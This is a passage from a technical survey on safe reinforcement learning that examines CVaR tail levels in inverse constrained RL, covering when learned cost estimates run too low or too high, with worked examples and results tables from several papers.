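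In most cases the agents with the CVaR limit broke the constraint less often, but sometimes they became too cautious to collect reward efficiently. Xu and Liu show both effects as learning curves and give no figures for their size. Since the agents knew the constraint, CVaR protected them against noise. The experiment doesn't show how CVaR performs when the learner is uncertain about the constraint itself.

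The tail level α must affect the results through training, because Xu and Liu set the budget at 0.00000001. This makes the constraint effectively hard, and α doesn't affect which policies satisfy a hard constraint. With noise in every movement, hardly any policy can meet such a budget exactly, so the agent's behavior depends on how the penalty steers it. In UAICRL's algorithm, the multiplier responds to the average cost, while the policy update compares actions by their tail cost. A lower α therefore changes which actions the penalty discourages most. In a grid world with a known constraint, for instance, the agent that predicted the whole cost distribution stayed farther from the forbidden cells than an agent with an ordinary critic.

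### Choosing the level after learning

A designer may want to learn a constraint once and decide later how cautiously to apply it. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) introduced a method for this, distribution-informed adaptive learning. The method learns the constraint from demonstrations of several tasks that share it, such as left and right turns at the same junction, and then trains an agent on a new task with a known reward.

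A network takes a run and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the run is safe. DIAL averages the lowest fraction α of this distribution and subtracts that average from one to get the run's cost. While learning the constraint, DIAL draws a new α at random for every update so that the network works for all values of α. For a new task, Yoo and Seo freeze the network and choose a single α by grid search. They used 0.1 in one task and 0.5 in the rest.

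DIAL computes a tail for each run separately and then averages over runs. Each run can therefore have its own worst case, like the legs of the journey in the earlier example, so the result can exceed the candidate tail of the whole policy. The prior also limits the effect of the level α. It gives a run a 10% chance of being safe on average, so a run about which the network has learned nothing already has an estimated cost of 0.9 at α = 1, and lowering α can add at most 0.1.

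Yoo and Seo map where the agent goes and which states the learned constraint marks as unsafe at different tail levels. With the same demonstrations, agents trained at low levels avoided risky states that agents trained at high levels entered. A low level matched the true constraint better when the expert had gone close to the edge of the forbidden area, but a high level did when the expert had kept well away from it, because much of the undemonstrated space was then permitted. But a learner that doesn't know the constraint can't tell how close the expert came to it.

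This also makes the grid search hard to repeat in practice. A designer who can measure only reward will tend to favour high tail levels, and needs an independent measure of violations to choose well.

The numerical results cover only the chosen tail levels. The single estimate is again the method of Anwar and colleagues, which here averages the constraints learned from the separate tasks.

| New task | Tail level | Budget | Cost, single estimate | Cost, DIAL | Reward, single estimate | Reward, DIAL |
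|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 36.2 | 92.9 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.5 | 5 | 86.1 | 3.66 | 694 | 693 |
| Move around a hazard | 0.5 | 10 | 74.7 | 4.32 | 210 | 213 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.1 | 25 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 10.6 |

DIAL kept its average cost within the budget in all four tasks, while the single estimate exceeded the budget in all four without earning noticeably more reward in any of them. But DIAL also starts the new task with a policy already trained to explore safely, and it learns one shared constraint instead of averaging several. The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from CVaR because it has no results for DIAL at α = 1.

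### Sweeps with known costs

The clearest figures on reward and cost at different tail levels come from agents that observe their costs directly. These agents are uncertain about cost only because of chance or imperfect training.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares three algorithms in two simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 10 per run. One limits the average cost. The other two are Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and the paper's variant with optimistic exploration, ORAC, each trained at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25.

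| Algorithm and tail level | Goal task: reward | Goal task: mean cost | Goal task: cost in worst quarter | Button task: reward | Button task: mean cost | Button task: cost in worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost limit (α = 1) | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Worst-Case, 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
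| Worst-Case, 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces costs by about two-thirds and reward by at most 5%. However, the algorithm with α = 1 was supposed to keep its average cost at or below 10, and its averages were 15.5 and 19.7. An agent that met this limit would probably have earned less reward, so the table understates how much reward is lost by keeping average cost within the limit and overstates the benefit of accounting for the tail.

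Comparing tail levels of 0.5 and 0.25 is fairer because the algorithm stays the same. In the goal task, moving to 0.25 reduced both algorithms' reward by 4 or 5%. In the harder button task, it reduced reward by 29% for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and 19% for ORAC, although rewards there varied widely between training runs. Despite this loss of reward, ORAC's cost in the worst quarter of runs fell only from 13.2 to 12.7, still above the budget.

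Lower reward can result from failed training as well as from safer behavior. The paper demonstrates this in a maze with two paths to the goal and a cost budget of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path gives more reward and usually costs 2, but it costs 20 when a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of runs. The short path's average cost is therefore 3.8 or 4.7, so an agent that limits average cost takes it. At α = 0.05, the short path's CVaR is 20, which exceeds the budget, so the long path is the right choice.

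Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learned the long path in six of ten training runs when the guard was present in 15% of runs, and in only three of ten when the guard was present in 10%. In the other training runs, the agent never learned to reach the goal. According to the paper, the critic overestimated the cost of the long path early on, so the agent avoided it and collected no experience that could have corrected the estimate. ORAC explores actions whose cost might be lower than it seems, and it learned the long path in all ten training runs at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%.

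The long path is the right choice even at a moderate tail level. Ignoring discounting, the short path exceeds the budget at any α below 0.9 with the more frequent guard and below 0.6 with the rarer one. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 here leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the critic's estimation task harder, since only one run in twenty falls in the tail. In experiments by Javed and colleagues, the robot near the grey terrain likewise did worse when trained on the tail alone.

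Lowering the tail cost can also do little about the feared event itself. In the paper's third test, an agent controls the temperature of a building for a month, with random power cuts. Cost measures departures from the desired temperature, with a limit of 720, and reward is a negative number reflecting demand on the grid. Compared with the average-cost algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic at α = 0.05 lowered the tail cost from 861 to 700, while reward fell from −606 to −1,418. But the average cost fell by 149, nearly as much as the tail cost. During power cuts, the temperature was still outside the comfort band 70% of the time, compared with 73% under the average-cost algorithm. The agent had met its tail limit mainly by controlling the temperature more closely when the power was on. ORAC reduced the time outside the band during power cuts to 65%, with a slightly higher tail cost of 703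 and somewhat better reward.

### Other ways to limit the tail

In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) train an agent without a cost critic, because errors in a critic's estimates make policies either too cautious or too bold. The agent labels its own runs as good if they earn enough reward within the cost limit, and bad otherwise. It learns to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones, and repeats this process as it improves. They report that the method outperformed leading algorithms on both CVaR of cost and expected cost in simulated robot tasks.

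In Hoang and colleagues' analysis, the ideal policy never produces a bad run. It would satisfy a CVaR limit at every level because even its worst run is within the limit. They acknowledge that chance in the environment may make such a policy unattainable. Their method also needs a person or system to judge whether a run broke the constraint. A learner with only a posterior would have to decide how many candidate constraints must forbid a run before it counts as bad, so it would again have to choose a level.

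Lee and colleagues report that their approach reduced violations of risk constraints on standard benchmarks, but their tail level selects the worst share of steps, not of runs. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 on ten steps of every 100-step run, and another incurs a cost of 1 on every step in a tenth of its runs and none in the rest. Both incur a cost on a tenth of all steps, so apart from discounting, they have the same per-step tail at every α. Over whole runs at α = 0.1, however, the first has a CVaR of 10 and the second a CVaR of 100. The per-step level suits a designer who worries about individual bad steps, and it shouldn't be compared directly with the levels in the table above.

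### Tail level and number of demonstrations

No published experiment seems to vary the tail level over candidate constraints and the number of demonstrations together. Yoo and Seo come closest, but they vary the two separately.

The robot experiments used 1, 10 and 50 demonstrations and drew the tail level at random during training. With more demonstrations, DIAL's agent visited a wider range of states and incurred more cost. In the task of moving around a hazard, its average cost rose from 0.35 with one demonstration to 1.10 with fifty, while the single-estimate method's cost rose from 0.38 to 1.75. An estimate that becomes less cautious as data accumulates could explain DIAL's increase, but not that of the single-estimate method, which has no tail to relax. At the junction, where the new task came with more aggressive traffic, an older method that uses no CVaR and treats mixtures of demonstrated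 behaviour as safe did slightly better than DIAL when demonstrations were few.

A small calculation shows how the tail level and the number of demonstrations might interact. Suppose an agent initially believes there is a 10% chance that a route is forbidden. If the route is permitted, the expert uses it in 10% of runs. Taking it costs 1 if it is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.5. In a new task, taking the route earns a high reward, so the agent will take it whenever the estimated cost is within the budget.

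| Demonstrations | If forbidden, chance the agent takes it: α = 1 | α = 0.2 | If permitted, chance the agent refuses it: α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The choice of tail level matters most when there are few demonstrations. With three, the mean lets the agent take a forbidden route every time, while α = 0.2 always prevents this but usually rules out the route even when it is permitted. With ten, α = 0.2 gives the same protection and loses half as much reward, because the expert has more often shown that the route is permitted. With thirty, the mean and α = 0.2 behave identically, since an expert who was free to use the route would almost certainly have done so.

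The α above which the agent takes the route also depends on the number of demonstrations. If the expert hasn't used the route, this threshold is 0.26 after three demonstrations and 0.48 after ten. With α fixed at 0.3, the agent would therefore take the route after the first three demonstrations but avoid it after seven more.

These figures depend on the prior. If the learner had started with a 50% probability that the route was forbidden, a single demonstration that avoided it would have raised that probability to 53%. The agent would then have refused the route at every tail level, including the mean.

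## When does the tail estimate still understate the cost?

Lowering the tail level α can't raise the estimated cost above the highest cost that any candidate constraint on the learner's list assigns. Suppose the true constraint assigns a cost of 9 to route B from the earlier example, while the ten candidates assign it 0, 1 or 2. The estimate then never exceeds 2, however low α is. With a budget of 2, the learner would accept the route at every tail level and incur a cost more than four times the budget.

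### Missing candidates

More demonstrations wouldn't correct this error if the constraint is hard, because they don't show how costly a violation is.

Giving the missing candidate a little probability helps. If the learner assigned 1% to a cost of 9 and scaled down the probabilities of the other ten candidates proportionally, the CVaR of route B would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 at α = 0.2, from 2 to 3.4 at α = 0.05, and from 2 to 9 at α = 0.01.

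Candidates are often missing because of how the designer describes the world. Papadimitriou and Brown's method, for instance, selects constraints from a fixed set of features. If the safe gap for a merging car depends on whether the road is wet, and wetness isn't one of the features, no candidate can express the true rule.

A designer could reserve some probability for the unknown, say 5% for a catch-all candidate that puts a cost of 9 on every undemonstrated route. But at α = 0.2, this reserve alone gives each of those routes a CVaR of at least 2.25, so a learner with a budget of 1 could only copy the expert. The designer can't determine from the demonstrations how large the reserve or its cost should be.

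### Wrong assumptions about the expert

The tail estimate can also understate the cost when the true constraint is among the candidates. The maximum-entropy likelihood is zero for any constraint that a demonstration violates, so if the expert strays into a forbidden cell once, the learner discards every candidate that forbids that cell, including the true one. The estimated cost of the cell is then zero at every tail level.

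A learner can allow for experts' mistakes, but it must assume how common they are. Suppose a route is forbidden and has a cost of 1, and a careless expert takes it in 10% of runs. The learner assumes that experts take a forbidden route in 1% of runs and a permitted one in 10%, and it starts with even odds that the route is forbidden.

| Demonstrations | Times the expert took the route | Probability that it is forbidden | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
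|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 19% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.07% | under 0.01 | 0.07 |

The estimate gets worse as data accumulates, and a lower tail level only delays the error. It would help more if the learner allowed for the possibility that the expert is careless. If it divides the "forbidden" half of its prior equally between slip rates of 1% and 10%, the probability that the route is forbidden is still 33% after 50 demonstrations, and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is still 1. The data can't show whether the route is permitted or the expert is careless, but CVaR stays high as long as carelessness remains probable enough.

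The tail estimate is also too low when the expert tolerates more risk than the learner assumes. As Gaurav and colleagues noted, a learner can fix the budget in advance and infer only the costs. If it sets the budget at 1 when the expert's budget was 2, it will infer half the true costs. Halving every cost halves the CVaR at every tail level, so a limit of 1 on the estimate allows a true tail cost of 2.

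Demonstrations from a different machine can also make the tail estimate understate the cost. Suppose the merging car learned from drivers whose cars had better brakes. Some of the gaps those drivers accepted would be too short for the merging car to stop in, yet the demonstrations count as evidence that those gaps are safe.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless when a learner infers rewards from unlimited data. The learner assumes that a function $f$ turns the expert's reward into behaviour, but the expert actually follows another function $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The error is harmless if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, for example in ranking all policies in the same order.

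They proved that, if the model $f$ leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct, the error is harmless only when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some change $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one. This means the expert must behave as the model would predict for a reward equivalent to the true one. In one common model, for example, the probability of an action grows exponentially with β times its value. An expert with half the assumed β behaves like one with the assumed β and rewards half as large. This error does no harm because halving the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies.

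The same mistake is harmful in ICRL. The reward is known there, so β determines how often an expert would take a route if it were allowed, and therefore how strongly the route's absence from the demonstrations suggests a constraint.

A second paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure error with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies identically. They don't use the ordinary distance between reward functions because it can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Their analysis covers the three most common models of the expert, including maximum causal entropy, which is closely related to the likelihood used in ICRL.

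Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner that favors simple explanations cannot infer both the reward and the model of the expert from a single data set. A designer therefore shouldn't expect to learn from the demonstrations how careless the expert was. Freedman and colleagues found that a learner's mistakes about which options the expert had can be catastrophic. In ICRL, if the learner's model omits an attractive route that the expert turned down, the learner has no basis for inferring a constraint there.

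These theorems are about rewards, and knowing the reward removes some of the ambiguity they describe. But an ICRL posterior concentrates on whatever best explains the demonstrations under the assumed model, so it can put high probability on a wrong answer in the same way.

### Too few draws from the posterior

Even with a correct posterior, the estimate tends to be low because the learner works with a finite number of draws. With draws $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the minimum formula for CVaR becomes

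$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

For a threshold $\eta$ fixed in advance, the expression in braces is correct on average. But the learner chooses the threshold after seeing the draws, and picks the one that makes the expression smallest for those draws. The average of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the averages, so

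$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] \;\le\; \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\eta)_+\big]\Big\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

With ten draws, the worst 10% is a single draw. Route B has a true CVaR of 2 at α = 0.1, but the draws have a 35% chance of missing the one candidate that puts its cost at 2. In that case the estimate is at most 1. Over many samples of ten, the estimate averages 1.6.

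The next table gives the average estimate for two routes. Route C has a 20% chance of costing 5, and the other has a 1% chance of costing 100. Otherwise, each route costs nothing.

| Draws | Route C, α = 0.2 (true CVaR 5) | Second route, α = 0.01 (true CVaR 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 88 |

The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of draws in the tail, which is $\alpha n$. Suppose every cost lies between 0 and $M$, and fix the threshold $\eta$ at the true VaR. The excess $(X-\eta)_+$ is then positive with probability at most $\alpha$ and never larger than $M$, so its variance is at most $\alpha M^2$. Averaging over $n$ draws and dividing by $\alpha$ gives a standard deviation of at most $M/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore requires twice as many draws to keep the same bound on the error.

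Optimisation makes the bias worse. Suppose there are 20 routes like C, each with an independent 20% chance of costing 5. With ten draws per route, each route has an 11% chance of appearing to cost nothing. The chance that at least one of the 20 appears to cost nothing is 90%, and a learner that looks for reward within the budget will tend to find it. With 100 draws per route, all of the routes would almost certainly fail a budget of 1 at α = 0.2.

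The designer can avoid the downward bias in a final check by choosing the policy and the threshold using one set of draws, then computing the expression in braces using a fresh set. Because the threshold does not depend on the draws being averaged, the result is on average at least as high as the true CVaR, though a single check can still come out low by chance.

### Errors in the cost critic

A learner that trains a critic has another source of error, even if its candidates and their probabilities are right. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* bounds the effect of this error on the tail when costs are known. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles, then

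$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{true}} - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{critic}}\big| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}} .$$

The worst case is a critic that is accurate everywhere except in the tail. With δ = 2, its CVaR could be wrong by 2.8 at α = 0.5 and by 20 at α = 0.01. To guarantee a true tail cost of at most 25, a designer would need to lower the training budget to 22.2 at α = 0.5 and to 5 at α = 0.01.

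The paper derives this tighter budget but doesn't use it in the experiments, because computing δ would require the true cost distribution and because the critic's training loss quickly became small. The second reason is weak, since a low loss means only that the critic's predictions are consistent with one another, and they can be consistent while all being too low.

The same paper has a theorem for heavy-tailed costs, but it limits the probability of a violation and doesn't correct the estimate. It assumes that costs beyond the VaR follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extremes. The distribution's shape parameter ν is 0 for an exponential tail and rises towards 1 as the tail gets heavier. If the true CVaR is within the budget, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most $\alpha/e$ when ν is 0 and $\alpha(1-\nu)^{1/\nu}$ otherwise. At α = 0.1, the limit is 3.7%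 for ν = 0 and 2.5% for ν = 0.5. (The paper's symbol ε stands for the share of outcomes outside the tail in this proof, but for the share inside it in the error bound.)

The limit is lower for heavier tails because a few extreme outcomes then account for more of the same CVaR. Violations are rarer, but some are much larger.

A posterior over a short list of constraints need not have a tail of this shape. For example, a policy whose cost is 1.01 with probability 19% and 0.8 otherwise has a CVaR just under 1 at α = 0.2. It exceeds a budget of 1 in 19% of cases, whereas the theorem's bound would be 7.4%. Without the tail assumption, the only guarantee is that the probability of exceeding the budget is at most α.

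*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* compares its algorithm, which bases the Lagrange multiplier on the CVaR of recent runs, with a version of Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic that has a quantile critic. Both were tested on ten simulated tasks with α = 0.5 and a budget of 25. The new algorithm had a lower average cost in six tasks and a higher one in three, and both had zero cost in the tenth. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic exceeded the budget only in the walker task, where its average cost was 29.1 and the new algorithm's was 5.1.

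These results are averages, not tail costs. They also don't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the two algorithms learn rewards differently. In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, every method's cost stayed above a budget of 0.1. The CVaR of recent runs is estimated from a finite sample, so it also tends to be too low when the tail contains only a few runs.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines why critics underestimate cost. When a policy breaks the constraint, training pushes it towards actions with low estimated cost. Some of those estimates are low only because of random error. Suppose two actions each cost 1, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.75. The critic then uses such low values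 as targets when it updates its estimates for earlier states, so the underestimation spreads to those states too.

Gao and colleagues checked whether critics underestimate costs in practice. They trained agents with two established algorithms and compared the critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 runs under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low in several environments.

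Their correction, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near states where the agent has recently incurred costs:

1. Store the costly states that the previous policy visited, in compressed form.
2. For each new state, find the 10 nearest stored states, at distances $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$, and compute the extra cost
$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{d_k^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001 .$$
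3. Rescale $c^I$ and multiply it by a weight, then add it to the observed cost when training the critic.
4. Raise the weight if the critic's estimates are below the costs of actual runs, and lower it if they are above.

The weight also shrinks during training, so the extra cost disappears over time. In eight simulated tasks with 10 million training steps each, MICE had fewer violations than the comparison methods and earned similar reward in most cases. The critic's error also moved towards zero. Gao and colleagues report these results as curves and give no numbers for the size of the bias.

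A fixed safety margin didn't work as well. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A margin helps when it raises the cost of dangerous states relative to others, which a constant can't do.

The critics in these tests predict the average cost, but the same selection of low estimates should also affect a CVaR critic. The effect is probably stronger at low tail levels, where the critic's estimates use fewer outcomes and so have larger random errors. In the two-action example, doubling the error to ±1 doubles the bias from 0.25 to 0.5. But critics can also overestimate the cost, as one did for the long path in the maze with the guard.

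MICE relies on costs that the agent observes. With a learned constraint, its memory would contain only states that the learned costs already mark as bad. A forbidden state would never enter the memory if every candidate assigned it zero cost.

### New tasks and new conditions

A cost estimate that was accurate in training can be too low when the reward or the environment changes. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare transferring a learned cost function to a new environment with transferring a learned reward correction, which adjusts the reward so that the expert's behaviour is optimal without a separate constraint. Like the penalty on the short path in the earlier example, a reward correction can stop working in a new environment. They derive general conditions under which a change in the rewards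 or the dynamics causes this failure.

For hard constraints, any learned cost function that explains the expert's policy in the old environment provably keeps the agent away from certain state-action pairs after the transfer. These are the pairs that would have earned more reward than the expert's own behaviour in both the old environment and the new one.

The guarantee depends on the expert having already turned down reward at the forbidden pair, so it doesn't cover an action that becomes attractive only in the new task. For example, drivers in a hurry gain nothing from staying close behind a lorry, so every candidate learned from them may assign zero cost to following closely. If so, a car that is later rewarded for saving fuel will follow closely at any tail level.

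The guarantee doesn't extend to soft constraints either. With a positive budget, an acceptable policy may visit any state-action pair, because discounting shrinks the cost of a visit that comes late enough. A change in the dynamics can therefore bring a bad action within the budget. Yue and colleagues argue that learned costs still transfer better than reward corrections, since a change in reward cannot cancel them. But α matters only when the budget is positive, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the cases where CVaR is useful.

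The experiments compared reward corrections with learned costs in four grid worlds. Random actions replaced the agent's choice in 5% of steps in the original environments and 10% in the new ones, where the reward for reaching the goal also rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. There, policies trained with reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while policies trained with learned costs ended with zero cost and the expert's level of reward.

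Reward corrections converged faster than learned costs in the original environments. This fits the theory, in which the upper bound on the number of samples is larger for learned costs by a factor that grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. In these tests the learner could sample any state and action, and could sample the expert's choice in any state, so the results don't show how well costs transfer when the learner has only a few demonstrations.

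*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) lets a CVaR limit override imitation when conditions change. The policy learns to copy the expert, and training adds a penalty whenever the policy's next state might be unsafe. The method predicts the next state assuming no disturbances, then considers every distribution within a distance ρ of that prediction. This distance is roughly the root-mean-square amount the outcomes would have to move from the prediction. The penalty is zero if even the distribution with the highest CVaR satisfies the safety limit.

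For a single limit, such as a position that must stay below 0.8, this worst CVaR is the predicted position plus a safety margin of $\rho/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With ρ = 0.1, the margin is 0.22 at α = 0.2 and 1 at α = 0.01. The margin has the same form as the bound on critic error because, for outcomes on a single scale, ρ is the root-mean-square difference between the quantiles.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that learned from 10 expert runs to fly in a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended where the circle reached its furthest points in two directions. Policies that only imitated the expert left the safe region, even without disturbances. The policy with the CVaR penalty followed the circle on the side far from the boundary and turned inward near it. They show the flight paths but don't report violation rates. They specified the safe region and chose ρ by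 experiment, so the test covers uncertainty about the drone's motion but not about the constraint.

Applied to learned costs, such a margin could protect against costs that no candidate includes, unlike lowering α. At α = 0.2, the margin would have to be 7.5, or a ρ of about 3.4, to cover the cost of 9 on route B. If the designer used the same ρ for every route, even route A, which the expert demonstrated, would have an estimated cost of 7.5, and no route would fit a budget of 1.

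## When does overestimating the cost do more harm than good?

Even small precautions can rule out every route when a designer combines them, because their effects multiply.

### How precautions compound

Suppose a route crosses ten stretches of road that the expert never used, all of which the true rule permits. A well-calibrated posterior gives each stretch an independent 5% chance of being forbidden, and crossing a forbidden stretch adds a cost of 1. The route's mean cost is then 0.5, and the budget is 3.

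Four things could make the learner stricter. The inference might give missing demonstrations too much weight and raise each 5% estimate to 20%. The designer might use CVaR at α = 0.2, compute CVaR separately for each stretch, or cut the budget to 1.

| Precautions | Estimated cost | Budget | Route allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Stricter posterior | 2.0 | 3 | Yes |
| CVaR of the whole route | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
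| CVaR of each stretch, added up | 2.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Lower budget | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Stricter posterior, CVaR of the whole route | 3.8 | 3 | No |
| Stricter posterior, CVaR of each stretch, lower budget | 10 | 1 | No |

Any one of these alone leaves the route available. In the last row, the posterior multiplies the estimated cost by 4, the separate tails multiply it by 5, and the budget is a third of its value in the first row, so the test is 60 times as strict. The posterior's factor of 4 is the easiest to overlook, because it is already in the learned constraint when the designer chooses α.

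### When no policy fits the budget

If the car can wait at no cost, the problem still has a solution. In the last row of the table, a learner that limits expected cost under each candidate could take the route in one run in ten and wait in the others.

The problem has no solution if waiting also exceeds the budget, perhaps because the expert never waited there either. Suppose driving earns 10 at an estimated cost of 10, waiting earns nothing at an estimated cost of 2, and the budget is 1. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and has a step size of 0.1. While the car drives, the multiplier rises by 0.9 per round. After two rounds it is 1.8, which makes driving worth −8 and waiting −3.6, so the car waits. Waiting is still over the budget, so the multiplier keeps rising by 0.1 per round without limit. After another 1,000 rounds it is about 102, and the learner would give up a reward of 9 to avoid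 0.1 of estimated cost.

An overestimate can keep affecting the car's behavior even after the estimate falls. Suppose new demonstrations then lower the estimated cost of driving to 0.5 and the estimated cost of waiting to zero. Driving is now well within the budget, but the car will not drive until the multiplier falls below 20, which takes about 800 more rounds.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a similar problem. They set the budget to the expert's cost under the learned constraint. Early in training, that constraint can be so poor that the policy cannot learn within the budget. They therefore add a buffer to the budget and shrink the buffer to zero as training proceeds. They also make the multiplier respond to how fast the cost is changing, which damps oscillations.

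### Why one task teaches too many prohibitions

The ICRL training loop raises the cost of states that the policy visits and the expert doesn't. Kim and colleagues point out that standard training methods keep the policy somewhat random, so it visits every reachable state with some probability. The loop therefore tends to put a cost on every state the expert didn't visit, whether or not it is dangerous.

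They tested this in a simulated maze of 100 cells, where a four-legged robot can walk through walls but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the right-hand column and two possible starting points. They collected 20 expert runs. The following counts come from their maps of the learned constraints.

| Constraint | Permitted cells marked as wall, out of 64 | Goal cells marked as wall, out of 10 |
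|---|---|---|
| Learned from one task | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 | 6 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 | 10 |
| Learned from all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

None of the four constraints missed a wall. The average and maximum in the second and third rows are relevant to CVaR. If the ten single-task constraints were equally likely candidates, the average would correspond to α = 1 and the maximum to a cell-by-cell tail at α = 0.1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 would then have added 17 false walls and blocked every goal. The comparison is loose because these constraints are not draws from a posterior. But they all contain the same kind of error, and a tail estimate makes that shared error worse.

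Training on all ten tasks together works because an expert heading for one goal walks through cells that an expert heading for another has no reason to enter. But the test used the same ten tasks for learning and evaluation, so it doesn't show how well the constraint would work with new goals. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine the constraint completely, but the proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 for a 100-cell grid with four moves. The proof also requires that the constraint reduced the reward of each of those experts. A weaker guarantee, which covers average safety on new tasks of the same kind, requires fewer tasks, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number needed.

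Restricting the form of the constraint also helps. In a single-task experiment, the learner was given the form of the constraint, a speed limit, and had to estimate only its value. The estimate was within 0.006 of the true limit of 0.75. The risk, as described in the previous section, is that the true constraint doesn't have the assumed form.

### Blaming the whole run for one bad step

A learner can also overestimate costs when it has seen unsafe behaviour but doesn't know which moment made it unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, study a learner that uses evaluators' labels instead of demonstrations. An evaluator looks at segments of the agent's own runs and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The learner copies that label to every step in the segment and trains a classifier on the steps. With enough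 data, the classifier's estimate that a state-action pair is safe becomes

$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if $p$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Unsafe pairs never appear in safe segments, so the learner catches all of them. But it also puts a cost on any harmless pair that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose a segment of $k$ steps contains a given harmless pair, and each of the other steps has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe. The segment is then safe with probability $0.95^{k-1}$. This falls below one half at 15 steps, so with segments of that length or longer the learner would forbid everything.

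Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of a policy is never below its true cost, as long as the labels cover every state-action pair. The excess equals the policy's discounted visits to misclassified pairs. A policy that meets the budget on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost.

The labels in these tests came from a script that reads the true cost function, so they contain no human error. The learner requests labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states, and it made about 1,950 requests on average in one comparison. In the tasks below, each label covered a whole run.

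| Task | Reward, known costs | Reward, learned costs | Steps in violation, known costs | Steps in violation, learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Half-cheetah | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Walker | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |

The agents with learned costs broke the constraint less often and earned less reward, as expected from the bias. The table exaggerates the drop in reward because it compares the best of several training runs with known costs to the average of six runs with learned costs. When the evaluator labelled single steps, which in theory removes the bias, a simple robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles earned a reward of 24.7 with learned costs and 26.2 with known costs.

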